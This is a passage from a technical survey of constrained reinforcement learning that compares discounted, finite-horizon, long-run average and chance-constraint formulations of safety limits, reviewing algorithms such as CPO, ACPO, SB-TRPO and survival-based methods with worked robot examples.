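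Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to Q-learning being inherently unstable without discounting, which fits the way errors spread through the Bellman equation. But BCQ-L also missed every limit with a discount factor of 0.99, so discounting alone doesn't make BCQ-L reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested only one robot and no discount factors between 0.99 and 1. Their comparison also can't show how discounting affects late costs, because a running robot uses torque throughout the episode. The unconstrained policy's plain totals are about ten times its discounted ones, roughly as the conversion formula predicts.

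### Discounted training, undiscounted limits

In most benchmarks for constrained reinforcement learning, the limit applies to the undiscounted total cost over a finite episode. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, give Safety Gym, Bullet-Safety-Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe as examples. They say the standard deep learning algorithms nevertheless treat these limits as if they applied to a discounted total over an endless run. CPO and its successors cannot simply set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, because the formula they use to predict how a policy update will change the cost contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

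Dai and colleagues measured the resulting error in a simple environment where an agent moves along a line and its cost depends on its position. They divided the error in the predicted change by the actual change. An algorithm that always predicted no change would score 1. The standard formula scored above 1, so using it to decide whether the next policy would meet the limit was worse than assuming no change.

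Recent papers still mix the two totals. *CSPO* defines its constraint on the discounted cost but plots the cost of whole episodes against the limit. *Saute RL* (2022) states that it uses an endless run for theoretical convenience and finite episodes in practice. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes its Safety Gym plots as showing the discounted cost, with a threshold of 25. Ray and colleagues also set a limit of 25, but on the plain total. With a discount factor of 0.99 and evenly spread costs, a discounted limit of 25 would allow 250 unsafe steps in 1,000, and all four sample episodes would pass.

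Algorithms often use both totals at once. Lim and Yoo note that existing implementations commonly use the cost of completed episodes to balance reward against safety. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets this balance, then depends on the plain total, while the critic that guides the policy estimates a discounted one. Such an algorithm can still meet the stated limit, but its critic is an inaccurate guide to which actions to change.

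### Ways to close the gap

The simplest remedy is to give the cost its own discount factor, closer to 1 than the reward's. *Saute RL* and *Feasible Actor-Critic* both define a separate factor, although *Feasible Actor-Critic* then sets both factors to 0.99. With a cost discount factor of 0.999, the converted limit for the sample episodes is 15.8. The early run still fails, with a cost of 24.7, and the late run still passes, with a cost of 9.3, but the early run's cost is now less than three times the late run's.

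A higher factor makes the critic's task harder. If costs are independent, as assumed earlier, the discounted total over 1,000 steps would have the variance of about 430 undiscounted steps instead of 50. Separate factors also complicate the penalty, because the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$ relies on reward and cost having the same weights. When the factors differ, the exchange rate between cost and reward changes over time. With 0.99 for the reward and 0.999 for the cost, a unit of cost is worth $\lambda$ units of reward at the start of the episode and about $92\lambda$ at step 500. The best policy then generally depends on the time. Ma and colleagues avoid this by restarting both discounts at the current state when they compare future reward and future cost, but this is not quite the original problem.

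A *finite-horizon critic* estimates the total remaining cost without discounting. Dai and colleagues give the critic the time step as an extra input so it can learn this total. The total is zero at the end of the episode, which provides a known value for estimating the totals at earlier steps. The designer has to know the episode's length, and the critic has to learn how the remaining cost varies with time as well as with the state.

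Dai and colleagues also replace the faulty formula for policy updates by calculating how a small change in the policy would alter the cost at each step of the episode. This requires a simulator whose physics they can differentiate, or a learned model of the environment, which takes extra time and computing power. In tests on four simulated tasks, 4.0%, 14.3%, 7.3% and 6.4% of the updates made when the policy was close to the limit broke it, compared with 6.0%, 30.7%, 18.3% and 9.5% for the best of six rival methods on each task. Two of the rivals also differentiated through the simulator and still broke the limit in 24% to 68% of such updates, so access to the simulator's gradients cannot explain the whole advantage. But those two used running multipliers, which tend to overshoot, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the choice of total.

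The third remedy keeps the discounted critic but sets the multiplier from the undiscounted total, as many implementations already do. If training settles with a positive multiplier, the average undiscounted total equals the limit the designer set. However, the multiplier scales all the critic's estimates equally, so it cannot correct how little weight the critic gives to later costs relative to immediate ones. Suppose a robot enters a one-way corridor where it will hit a shelf 300 steps later. At the entrance, the critic gives that collision a weight of only 0.05. To deter the robot from entering, the multiplier would have to be about 20 times as large as for an immediate collision, which would make the robot far too cautious about nearby obstacles.

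This remedy also needs an up-to-date episode total, which is hard to get when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel and the policy changes every few steps. Lim and Yoo used CPO to update the policy after every 10 steps from each of 2,000 environments. A 1,000-step episode therefore spans 100 updates, so its total mostly reflects older policies. When they reused the latest completed total between episodes, the final costs were 55.5 and 65.9 on two navigation tasks with a limit of 25.

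Lim and Yoo then started groups of robots at different points in the episode, so that each batch of short segments covered all of it. Adding up the segment costs estimated the episode total under the current policy, and using this estimate brought the final costs down to 27.1 and 28.6. To get below 25, they added a safety margin for sampling error and for the influence of older policies on where each segment started. This lowered the costs to 13.9 and 14.4, but also cut the reward on the first task by almost half. With 8,000 environments, the estimates were more precise and the margin smaller, and the reward fell by only about a tenth.

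Lim and Yoo also tried replacing the recorded costs with the critic's average value over all the states in the batch. Even with the margin, this version exceeded the limit in three of six settings, while the version with recorded costs never did. They point to critics trained on short segments as a weakness. Averaging the critic's values also gives late violations more weight, because each unsafe step contributes to the value of every earlier state, and late steps have more states before them. On the sample episodes, an exact critic with a discount factor of 0.99 would average 2.30 for the scattered episode, 0.30 for the early run, 2.50 for the late run and 2.48 for the single severe step. The early run has the lowest average, although its total discounted from the start of the episode was by far the highest.

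## Long-run averages

A plain total needs an episode that ends, and a discounted total needs a discount factor. A production line that runs day and night has no natural end, and nothing about a faulty part suggests a discount factor. Its designer can instead limit the *long-run average cost*, the cost per step over an endless run:

$$J_c(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\right].$$

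With a binary cost, the long-run average is the share of steps that are unsafe, so a limit of 0.01 allows 1% of steps to be unsafe. If a robot repeated any one of the four sample episodes forever, its long-run average would be 0.025, regardless of how many unsafe steps came in a row.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) give the example of a wireless sensor that earns a reward for each packet it delivers and must keep its average power use under a limit. It can save power by holding packets back until the channel is clear or the queue gets too long. In their view, discounting suits money, which loses value through inflation, while an average treats the present and the future alike.

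The average can also be worked out from the *stationary distribution* $d_\pi(s)$, the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in each state over an endless run. If $c_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of a step in state $s$, then

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, c_\pi(s).$$

A robot that spends 2% of its time in danger zones at a cost of 1, and 0.1% in contact with shelves at a cost of 5, has an average cost of $0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025$.

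### Two opposite policies

Suppose the cost is binary, and one policy is unsafe at each of the first 1,000 steps and safe from then on, while another does the reverse. The table multiplies the discounted total by $1-\gamma$ to put both measures on the same scale.

| Measure | Unsafe, then safe | Safe, then unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100 | 0.0043 |
| The same, times $1-\gamma$ | 0.99996 | 0.00004 |
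| $\gamma = 0.999$, times $1-\gamma$ | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| $\gamma = 0.9999$, times $1-\gamma$ | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| $\gamma = 0.99999$, times $1-\gamma$ | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 1 |

A burst of violations that eventually ends, even after a million steps, has no effect on the long-run average, because the average is taken over an endless run. The discounted total does count early bursts, but it gives almost no weight to violations in the distant future. Suppose the permitted rate is 0.025, which converts to a discounted limit of 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. The first policy then meets the average limit but exceeds the discounted one, and the second does the reverse. A designer who objects to both policies can impose both limits, which requires a second multiplier.

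Multiplying the discounted total by $1-\gamma$ gives a weighted average of the costs, because the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights spread over more steps and become nearly equal, so the weighted average approaches the long-run average. The longer a run takes to reach its long-run behavior, the closer to 1 the factor has to be. For the first policy to meet a limit of 0.025, the effective horizon has to be about 40,000 steps, which means a factor of about 0.999975.

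### States that the agent cannot leave

Most results on long-run averages assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that under any policy the robot can eventually get from any state to any other and doesn't move through them in a fixed cycle. The average then doesn't depend on the starting state, because where the robot starts doesn't affect the share of time it spends in each state over the long run. One long run is also enough to estimate the average.

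An unsafe state that the robot cannot leave breaks this assumption. Suppose the warehouse robot can fall into a stairwell, where it blocks the exit at a cost of 1 per step forever. A policy with a one in a million chance of falling at each step will eventually fall, so its long-run average is 1, the same as for a policy that drives straight into the stairwell. If the fall instead costs 25 once and nothing afterward, both averages are 0. The average does not reflect how long the robot stayed upright in either case.

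The starting state can matter too. If the robot has a 3% chance of falling as it leaves its charging station, and is safe from then on if it doesn't fall, its expected average cost is 0.03. But about 97 runs out of 100 have an average of 0, and the rest have an average of 1. Learning also suffers, because a robot that falls while exploring can never try anything else.

A common remedy is to restart the robot and penalize it for the failure. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, trained simulated robots to run. When one fell, they subtracted 100 from its reward and let it continue from a random starting state. The size of this penalty hardly affected their results, but it would matter a great deal under a safety limit. If a fall has a cost of 100 and the limit on average cost is 0.025 per step, the robot may fall once every 4,000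 steps. This is a sensible way to treat falls that a technician can repair, but it would also allow injuries that nobody can undo, provided they were rare enough.

### Why the discounted guarantee breaks down

Since the discounted total approaches the average, a designer might simply run CPO with a very high discount factor. The trouble is that CPO's guarantee weakens as the factor rises. The guarantee depends on a bound on how much the cost can change when the policy changes. It uses the *advantage* $A(s,a)$ of an action, which for costs is the extra future cost of taking that action instead of following the policy's usual behaviour. On the scale of an average, the bound for a change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is

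$$(1-\gamma)\big(J_\gamma(\pi') - J_\gamma(\pi)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)] + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\, D,$$

where $J_\gamma$ is the discounted total cost, $D$ is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. The first expectation is over states that the old policy visits and actions that the new one takes. It is an estimate of the change, and the second term is a margin for error.

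If $D = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the margin is about 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 2 at 0.999. A binary cost can't average more than 1, so a margin of 2 allows any average cost. Zhang and Ross proved that the margin grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

The actual change in cost doesn't grow like this. The margin is so large because it allows for the worst case, in which one different action sends the robot to different states for the whole effective horizon. In an ergodic environment, the effect of one action fades as the robot returns to its usual pattern. Zhang and Ross therefore replaced the horizon with *Kemeny's constant*, which measures how fast the effect fades. It is the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the stationary distribution, and it is the same from every starting state. Their bound stays finite, and it is tighter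 when the robot can reach any state quickly.

### Average-Constrained Policy Optimization

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) built on this work to adapt CPO to average costs. They present Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO) as the first practical algorithm of its kind for average-cost constraints with neural-network policies.

Because the undiscounted total of an endless run is usually infinite, ACPO's critic learns the *bias function* instead, which adds up how far each future cost is above or below the average:

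$$\bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big(c_t - J_c(\pi)\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Suppose a policy has an average cost of 0.025, and from a certain state it will incur a cost of 10 over the next 100 steps before returning to normal. An average stretch of 100 steps costs 2.5, so the bias of that state is 7.5. The bias function satisfies a Bellman equation with no discount factor,

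$$\bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[c - J_c(\pi) + \bar V(s')\big],$$

so the critic can still learn from single steps once the algorithm has estimated the average from recent data.

David Blackwell showed in 1962 that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the discounted value of a state is approximately $J_c(\pi)/(1-\gamma) + \bar V(s)$, which connects the two kinds of critic. The first term is the same for every state and grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Only the second term, the bias, helps the agent choose between states, and ACPO learns it without the first term.

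Each ACPO update looks for the policy with the highest expected reward advantage, subject to two conditions. The current average cost plus the expected cost advantage has to stay within the limit, and the new policy has to stay in a *trust region*, the set of policies within a small distance $\delta$ of the old one. In practice, the algorithm solves a simplified version that treats reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters.

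When no policy inside the trust region meets the limit, ACPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost directly. CPO does too, but ACPO's step also moves partly in the direction that lowers the reward. Agnihotri and colleagues reason that in their environments, giving up reward also tends to reduce violations. They gave the cost direction a weight of 0.75 and the reward direction 0.25. In their tests, this setting and the pure cost step performed best. After the recovery step, ACPO shrinks the change until the new policy approximately meets the constraint, and keeps the old policy if ten attempts fail.

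ACPO also comes with a bound on the violation after an update:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \sqrt{2(\delta + V)}\;\nu.$$

Here $V$ is the square of the current policy's excess over the limit, or zero if it meets the limit, and $\nu$ is the largest expected cost advantage times a factor for how slowly the environment mixes. For this factor, Agnihotri and colleagues replace Kemeny's constant with $(1-\lambda)^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. They call the result a tighter bound, but a small example contradicts it.

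Suppose a robot in a danger zone has a probability of 0.005 of leaving it at each step. In the safe zone, a careful action takes the robot into danger with a probability of 0.005, and a careless action always does. If the robot is always careful, it spends 50% of its time in danger. If it is careless at one in 1,000 steps in the safe zone, it spends 54.5% of its time in danger, a rise of 4.5 percentage points. ACPO's factor is 10 here, which allows a rise of at most 0.5 points, so its bound fails. The factor that Zhang and Ross derive from Kemeny's constant is 100, which allows 5 points, so their bound holds.

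With the larger factor, the guarantee would still be loose. For a factor of 100, a largest expected advantage of 0.1 and Agnihotri and colleagues' step size of $\delta = 10^{-4}$, a policy that meets a limit of 0.025 could have an average cost of up to 0.166 after one update. This doesn't affect their experiments, because ACPO never calculates the factor.

### Tests on four tasks

Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO on four tasks, with five training runs of each method. In Circle, which comes from the CPO experiments, a robot runs in a circle. In Gather, the robot collects green balls and avoids red ones. They ran both tasks with a simple point-shaped robot and with a four-legged "ant". The other two tasks involve traffic. In Grid, the agent controls the lights at a three-by-three network of junctions, and in Bottleneck, it steers some of the vehicles where lanes merge.

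They trained CPO, its close variant PCPO, and PPO with a discount factor of 0.999. They also tested ATRPO (Zhang and Ross's algorithm for average rewards) and BVF-PPO, which turns the limit on total cost into a constraint on each state. They scored every method on its average reward and cost over test runs of 1,000 steps.

On Gather with the point robot, ACPO earned 52.5% more reward than CPO and 36.1% more than PCPO, without more violations. With the ant, it earned 41.1% more than CPO and 61.5% more than PCPO while meeting the limit. On Grid and Bottleneck, ACPO still exceeded the limit at times, which Agnihotri and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the behaviour. Averaging the costs may also contribute, because an average doesn't measure how long something lasts, and both stated requirements are limits on duration. No light should stay red for more than 5 consecutive seconds, and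 other vehicles should not crawl for more than 10 seconds.

The comparison of ACPO with PPO and ATRPO is weak. Agnihotri and colleagues say they gave both algorithms a Lagrangian form, but they chose the weight on cost by hand for each task and kept it fixed during training, so it has all the drawbacks of a fixed penalty. On Ant-Gather, Bottleneck and Grid, neither algorithm met the limit with any weight. In experiments by Ray and colleagues, methods that updated the multiplier during training enforced limits far better than CPO, so such a multiplier would have been a harder test for ACPO.

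### Whether the scoring favours ACPO

Scoring on averages somewhat favors methods that train on averages. But a designer who cares about the long run should score policies that way, and researchers normally evaluate these simulated robots without discounting. ATRPO also trains on averages but was among the worst performers on several tasks, so training on averages was not enough to do well.

The discount factor may have mattered more than the scoring. At 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, the same length as the test runs, so the mismatch between training and scoring was moderate. But high factors make training harder. When Zhang and Ross tried several factors for TRPO, a standard trust-region algorithm without constraints, 0.99 worked best for two robots and 0.95 for the third. The methods that ACPO beat might have scored higher with a lower factor, even when scored on averages.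 ACPO also has a different recovery step, so we can't attribute its advantage over CPO to the aggregation alone.

Zhang and Ross ran a cleaner comparison of ATRPO with TRPO at its best discount factor, though only for rewards. They trained ten policies with each method and scored them on total undiscounted reward. On the simplest robot, the two methods performed about equally. On Humanoid, the hardest, ATRPO earned 50.1% more reward over test runs of up to 1,000 steps and 913% more over runs of up to 10,000. All ten ATRPO policies ran for 10,000 steps without falling, while half of the TRPO policies fell within about 450 steps. Agnihotri and colleagues scored ACPO over only 1,000 steps, so their experiments don't show whether costs stay low over longer runs.

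### Theory for environments that are not ergodic

When the designer knows the transition probabilities and the environment is ergodic, linear programming works as it does for discounted costs, except that long-run frequencies of state-action pairs replace the discounted ones. When the agent has to learn the probabilities, researchers measure its total violation over $T$ steps and its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy that meets the limit.

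Aggarwal and colleagues describe algorithms for small ergodic problems whose regret over $T$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ and whose total violation is zero. That total sums each step's cost minus the limit, so safe stretches can cancel unsafe ones. For large problems with general policies such as neural networks, regret and violation both grow as $T^{4/5}$ in their analysis. Ignoring constants, the two rates average 0.001 and 0.063 per step after a million steps. Both averages shrink towards zero as $T$ grows, but the second shrinks much more slowly.

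Much recent theory replaces ergodicity with a weaker condition. In a *weakly communicating* environment, the robot can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. A policy may keep the robot in one room forever, as long as another policy would let it leave. Aggarwal and colleagues describe this as the largest class of environments for which one can hope to prove guarantees that hold in every case.

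Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, proved that strong duality holds in weakly communicating environments. This means that, with the right Lagrange multiplier, the best value of the Lagrangian equals the best reward that any policy can earn within the limit. The proof is complicated by the fact that a fixed rule cannot produce every combination of long-run frequencies. For example, a robot may be able to stay in either of two rooms forever, but no fixed rule can make it spend exactly half its time in each and none in the doorway. A rule that makes the robot change rooms very rarely can come arbitrarily close, so the best achievable value is the same as if the combination were possible. The proof doesn't cover environments with several traps, because no single policy can connect all the states there. Whether strong duality holds in those environments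 remains unclear.

Yu, Bae and Lee drop the multiplier in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026). They use *state augmentation*, which adds a summary of past costs, here the running excess over the limit, to what the agent observes. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the excess grows and adds it back when the excess shrinks, so the total penalty depends only on the final excess. The penalty is zero while the agent is under the limit and rises more steeply as the excess grows, up to a fixed maximum slope. Both regret and violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, which Yu and colleagues say no efficient algorithm had achieved in small weakly communicating problems. Efficient methods had previously reached $T^{2/3}$.

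The method is far from practical for robots. Its computation grows as $T^{5/2}$, so a run ten times as long takes about 316 times as much computing. Yu and colleagues tested it on a small artificial problem, with ten trials of 32,000 steps. They also list a 2026 result by Satheesh and Aggarwal that achieves the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for general policies. That result requires each policy to settle into a single set of states, and it has additional error terms that can grow in proportion to $T$.

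Experiments with neural networks lag behind the theory. The doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents ACPO again, with learning curves from five runs. The case for average-cost constraints in deep reinforcement learning therefore still rests largely on the 2024 experiments. A comparison with a running multiplier over much longer test runs would be a stronger test.

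## Limits on any violation, and survival

Totals and averages permit some unsafe behaviour in every run. When nobody can undo a harm, the designer may care only about whether it happens at all. A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step:

$$\Pr\big(c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, at most one episode in 100 may contain a violation. This limit is joint, meaning that it covers all the steps together. A separate 1% limit on each step would be far weaker, because over 1,000 independent steps it would allow a violation in almost every episode.

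Each of the four sample episodes counts as one failed episode, whether the robot was unsafe once or 25 times. This way of counting suits a robot that carries a single glass, but it works less well for one that handles glasses all day, because after the first breakage the constraint gives the robot no reason to protect the rest.

### Replacing the probability with a count

The probability of any violation is not a sum of costs over steps, so an algorithm cannot turn it directly into a penalty on each step. Wachi and colleagues call the constraint quite challenging to solve directly and find that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One common approximation is the *union bound*. Let $K$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. If the episode contains a violation, $K$ is at least 1, and otherwise it is 0. The probability of a violation therefore can't exceed the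 average of $K$:

$$\Pr(K \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[K] = \sum_t \Pr(c_t > 0).$$

The right-hand side is the expected total of a binary cost, which standard algorithms can handle. Any policy that keeps this expected total below $\delta$ also keeps the probability of a violation below $\delta$, but many policies that meet the probability limit don't meet the limit on the expected total.

To see how many, note that safe episodes add nothing to the expected count. It therefore equals the probability of a violation times the average count in episodes that have one, which gives

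$$\Pr(K \ge 1) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[K]}{\mathbb{E}[K \mid K \ge 1]}.$$

Suppose 1% of a policy's episodes contain a run of 25 unsafe steps and the rest are safe. The probability of a violation is 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.25. If the designer applies the limit of 0.01 to the expected count instead of the probability, such runs can occur in at most one episode in 2,500. Because the unsafe steps come in runs, this limit is 25 times too strict. If each step instead had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being unsafe, the expected count over 1,000 steps would be 0.01 and the probability of a violation would be 0.00995, so the two limits would be nearly equivalent.

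The factor also grows as steps get shorter, because the same contact then lasts more steps. Raising the limit on the count to 0.25 would correct for runs of 25 steps, but if training shortens the runs to 5 steps, the same limit allows violations in 5% of episodes.

A designer can avoid the factor by recording a cost of 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at every later one. The expected total then equals the probability of a violation. This requires augmenting the state with a flag for whether a violation has already happened, because the same position has a different future cost before and after the first one. However, this cost gives the algorithm little to learn from. Early in training, when almost every episode contains a violation, shortening a run of unsafe steps from 25 to 5 does not change the total. Later, when one episode in 100 contains a violation, most small batches contain no violations.

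### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained policies for real robots. Their theory covers joint chance constraints, but training on these directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. They instead trained on the expected number of violations, with a small extra cost near the edge of the safe region.

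They also discounted the count, which worked better in practice but weakens the guarantee. They convert the limit to the discounted scale as Ma and colleagues do. But violations may all come at the end of the episode, where the weights are smallest. In an episode of $N$ steps, a limit of $\delta$ therefore only guarantees that

$$\Pr(K \ge 1) \le \kappa\,\delta, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

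For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, $\kappa$ is about 1.3 at a discount factor of 0.999 and about 30 at 0.99, so at the lower factor a 1% limit guarantees only that the chance of a violation is at most 30%. For the drone's 1,000-step episodes, $\kappa$ at 0.99 is about 2,300, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Dividing the permitted violation count by $\kappa$ restores the original guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

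The algorithm, RSGF-RL, makes each update as close as possible to the direction that most improves reward, subject to a condition on the predicted cost. If the policy exceeds the limit, the update must remove a fixed fraction of the excess, and if the policy is under the limit, the update may use up only a fixed fraction of the remaining room. A policy that starts safe would stay safe throughout training if the estimates were perfect. Mestres and colleagues prove that when they are imperfect, the violation probably stays within a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes per update.

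The experiments trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl. When squatting, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground, and when crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres. The safety measure was the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the quantity a joint chance constraint limits. In walking, RSGF-RL had far fewer such episodes than unconstrained PPO and earned comparable reward by the end. In squatting, RSGF-RL was safer than both CPO and PPO with a running multiplier. It earned more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO with a running multiplier. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but only with a suitable coefficient.

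The policies then ran on the physical humanoid and on a small Crazyflie drone without further training, and the drone dodged obstacles that approached it. The proofs don't cover these policies, because training used fewer episodes per update than the theory requires, and different step sizes. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their proven bounds are loose compared with the safety they observed.

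### A limit of zero

If the designer permits no violations, the choice of aggregation matters much less. Costs can't be negative, so a limit of zero on the discounted total, the finite total, the expected cost of the worst step or the probability of any violation allows the same policies, those that never incur a cost. The long-run average is the exception, because a burst of violations that eventually ends doesn't change it.

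The four measures still give a learning algorithm very different signals. Suppose 1% of a policy's episodes match the late run and the rest are safe. The expected total is 0.25, while the expected worst step and the probability of a violation are both 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted total is about 0.00001.

Standard algorithms also work poorly when the cost limit is zero. *SB-TRPO* points out that a running multiplier can then never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit. If the multiplier starts too low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it climbs too high, it cannot come back down.

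Until CPO can reach zero cost within one update, it takes only recovery steps, which ignore reward. In an example adapted from *SB-TRPO*, the warehouse robot's goal is in a side room, where one action is dangerous and another is safe. The best policy enters the room and takes the safe action. But while the robot still sometimes takes the dangerous action, entering the room raises the expected cost. If the robot enters in 20% of episodes at the start of training, CPO will therefore never teach it to enter more often.

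At each update, the SB-TRPO algorithm finds the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires only a fraction $\beta$ of it, which leaves room to improve the reward. In practice, it computes one step that is best for reward and another that is best for cost, and mixes them. Suppose the cost step would lower the expected cost by 2, the reward step would raise the expected cost by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.75. The update then has to lower the cost by 1.5, so the mix is five parts cost step to one part reward step.

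Setting $\beta = 1$ gives CPO's behaviour. For any positive $\beta$ below 1, *SB-TRPO* proves that exact updates in a finite problem converge to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The neural-network version has only a local guarantee, which assumes exact gradients.

The experiments compare SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, all with a limit of zero. Each method had five training runs of 20 million steps. The table gives the share of episodes without any violation, followed by the average reward when unsafe episodes count as zero. TRPO-Lagrangian is TRPO with a running multiplier.

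| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 81%, 11 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 78%, −0.49 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 89%, −0.19 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 79%, 0.09 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 75%, 0.23 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 60%, 72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 33%, 1.3 |

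SB-TRPO earned positive reward on every task, whereas CPO was often safe but useless. But on the four Push and Goal tasks, between 21% and 34% of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation, and CPO was safer on three of them. No method came close to zero violations on these tasks. *SB-TRPO* attributes this partly to sparse costs and sampling noise, and recommends extra safeguards for deployed policies.

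These results also show that average cost can be a poor guide to the probability of a violation. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO's total cost averaged 18 per episode and 32% of episodes were unsafe, so the unsafe episodes had an average cost of about 56. The policy would meet the usual Safety Gym limit of 25, even though almost a third of its episodes contain a violation. The union bound is useless for estimating the probability here because its value, 18, is far above 1.

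A designer who needs zero violations can restrict the policy's actions. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a final layer of the policy replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that keeps a safe retreat available. The policy was safe in every test, on systems with up to 10 state variables. But unlike most of the algorithms described so far, the method needs known, deterministic physics.

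### Ending the episode at a violation

*Early termination* stops a training episode at its first unsafe step. The count $K$ can then only be 0 or 1, so the union bound becomes exact. Early termination also penalises violations without a penalty coefficient, because the agent loses the reward it would have earned afterwards.

The size of this penalty depends on the task rather than the harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step loses almost 100 units of future reward if it violates the constraint at the start of a 1,000-step episode, but only about 22 if it does so at step 975. If rewards are negative, such as −1 for each step until the robot finishes a delivery, the robot can avoid further negative rewards by violating the constraint. The robot also never practises leaving a danger zone, since the episode ends as soon as it enters one.

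Milosevic and colleagues developed *stochastic decision horizons* to work out which constrained problem such methods solve, and to make the ending gradual. After each step, an imaginary process continues with probability

$$\alpha(s,a) = e^{-\lambda c(s,a)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed strength, not the Lagrange multiplier. A safe step always continues. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a step of cost 1 continues with a probability of 0.905, and a step of cost 25 with a probability of 0.082. The simulator keeps running in either case. Only the value that the critic learns changes:

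$$Q(s,a) = \alpha\, r + \gamma\,\alpha\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

An unsafe step of cost 1 therefore removes 9.5% of the current reward and all future rewards. If the robot stays in danger, its effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 10. Rewards must not be negative, because scaling down a negative reward would benefit the agent.

### Violations as hazards

The corresponding constraint is on survival. Pick a random time $T$ that equals $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and let $G_t$ be the total cost up to and including step $t$. The policy must survive until $T$ with a probability of at least $\rho$:

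$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda G_T}\big] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda G_t}\big] \ge \rho.$$

The objective changes too, because the reward at time $T$ counts only if the process has survived. Since the objective and the constraint both depend on survival, the Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ becomes a bonus that the algorithm adds to every reward before scaling by $\alpha$, so the agent earns more the longer it survives. A designer can combine several kinds of violation in $\alpha$ and still needs only one multiplier.

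This model treats a violation as a hazard that might end the run, not as the use of a transferable budget. Each violation reduces the remaining probability of survival by the same fraction, regardless of earlier steps. Milosevic and colleagues prefer this model for walking because excessive torque is a sign that the gait is getting worse at that moment.

For the same reason, the method cannot enforce a budget in each run. Suppose a robot can arrive at the same doorway with its budget intact or used up. A budget would allow a risky action in the first case and forbid it in the second. The continuation probability depends only on the current state and action, so it is the same in both cases unless the state includes the cost so far.

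The table gives the survival value of each sample episode for $\lambda = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, assuming that no costs follow step 999.

| Episode | Discounted total | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 2.04 | 0.84 |
| Early run | 22.2 | 0.15 |
| Late run | 0.0012 | 1.00 |
| Single severe step | 0.164 | 0.99 |

Each episode has the same 8% chance of surviving all its violations, because each has a total cost of 25. The values in the table differ only because the random time $T$ usually comes early. The late run's violations barely lower its survival value, which is 0.99995. A larger $\lambda$ would barely change this, since a violation at step 975 would leave a survival value of 0.99994 even if the first violation always ended the process. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 does help, lowering the late run's value to 0.66.

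Survival also becomes less sensitive to further violations as they accumulate, because it is already low. Extending the early run from 25 to 50 steps raises its discounted total from 22.2 to 39.5, but lowers its survival only from 0.15 to 0.09.

### When survival determines the discounted total

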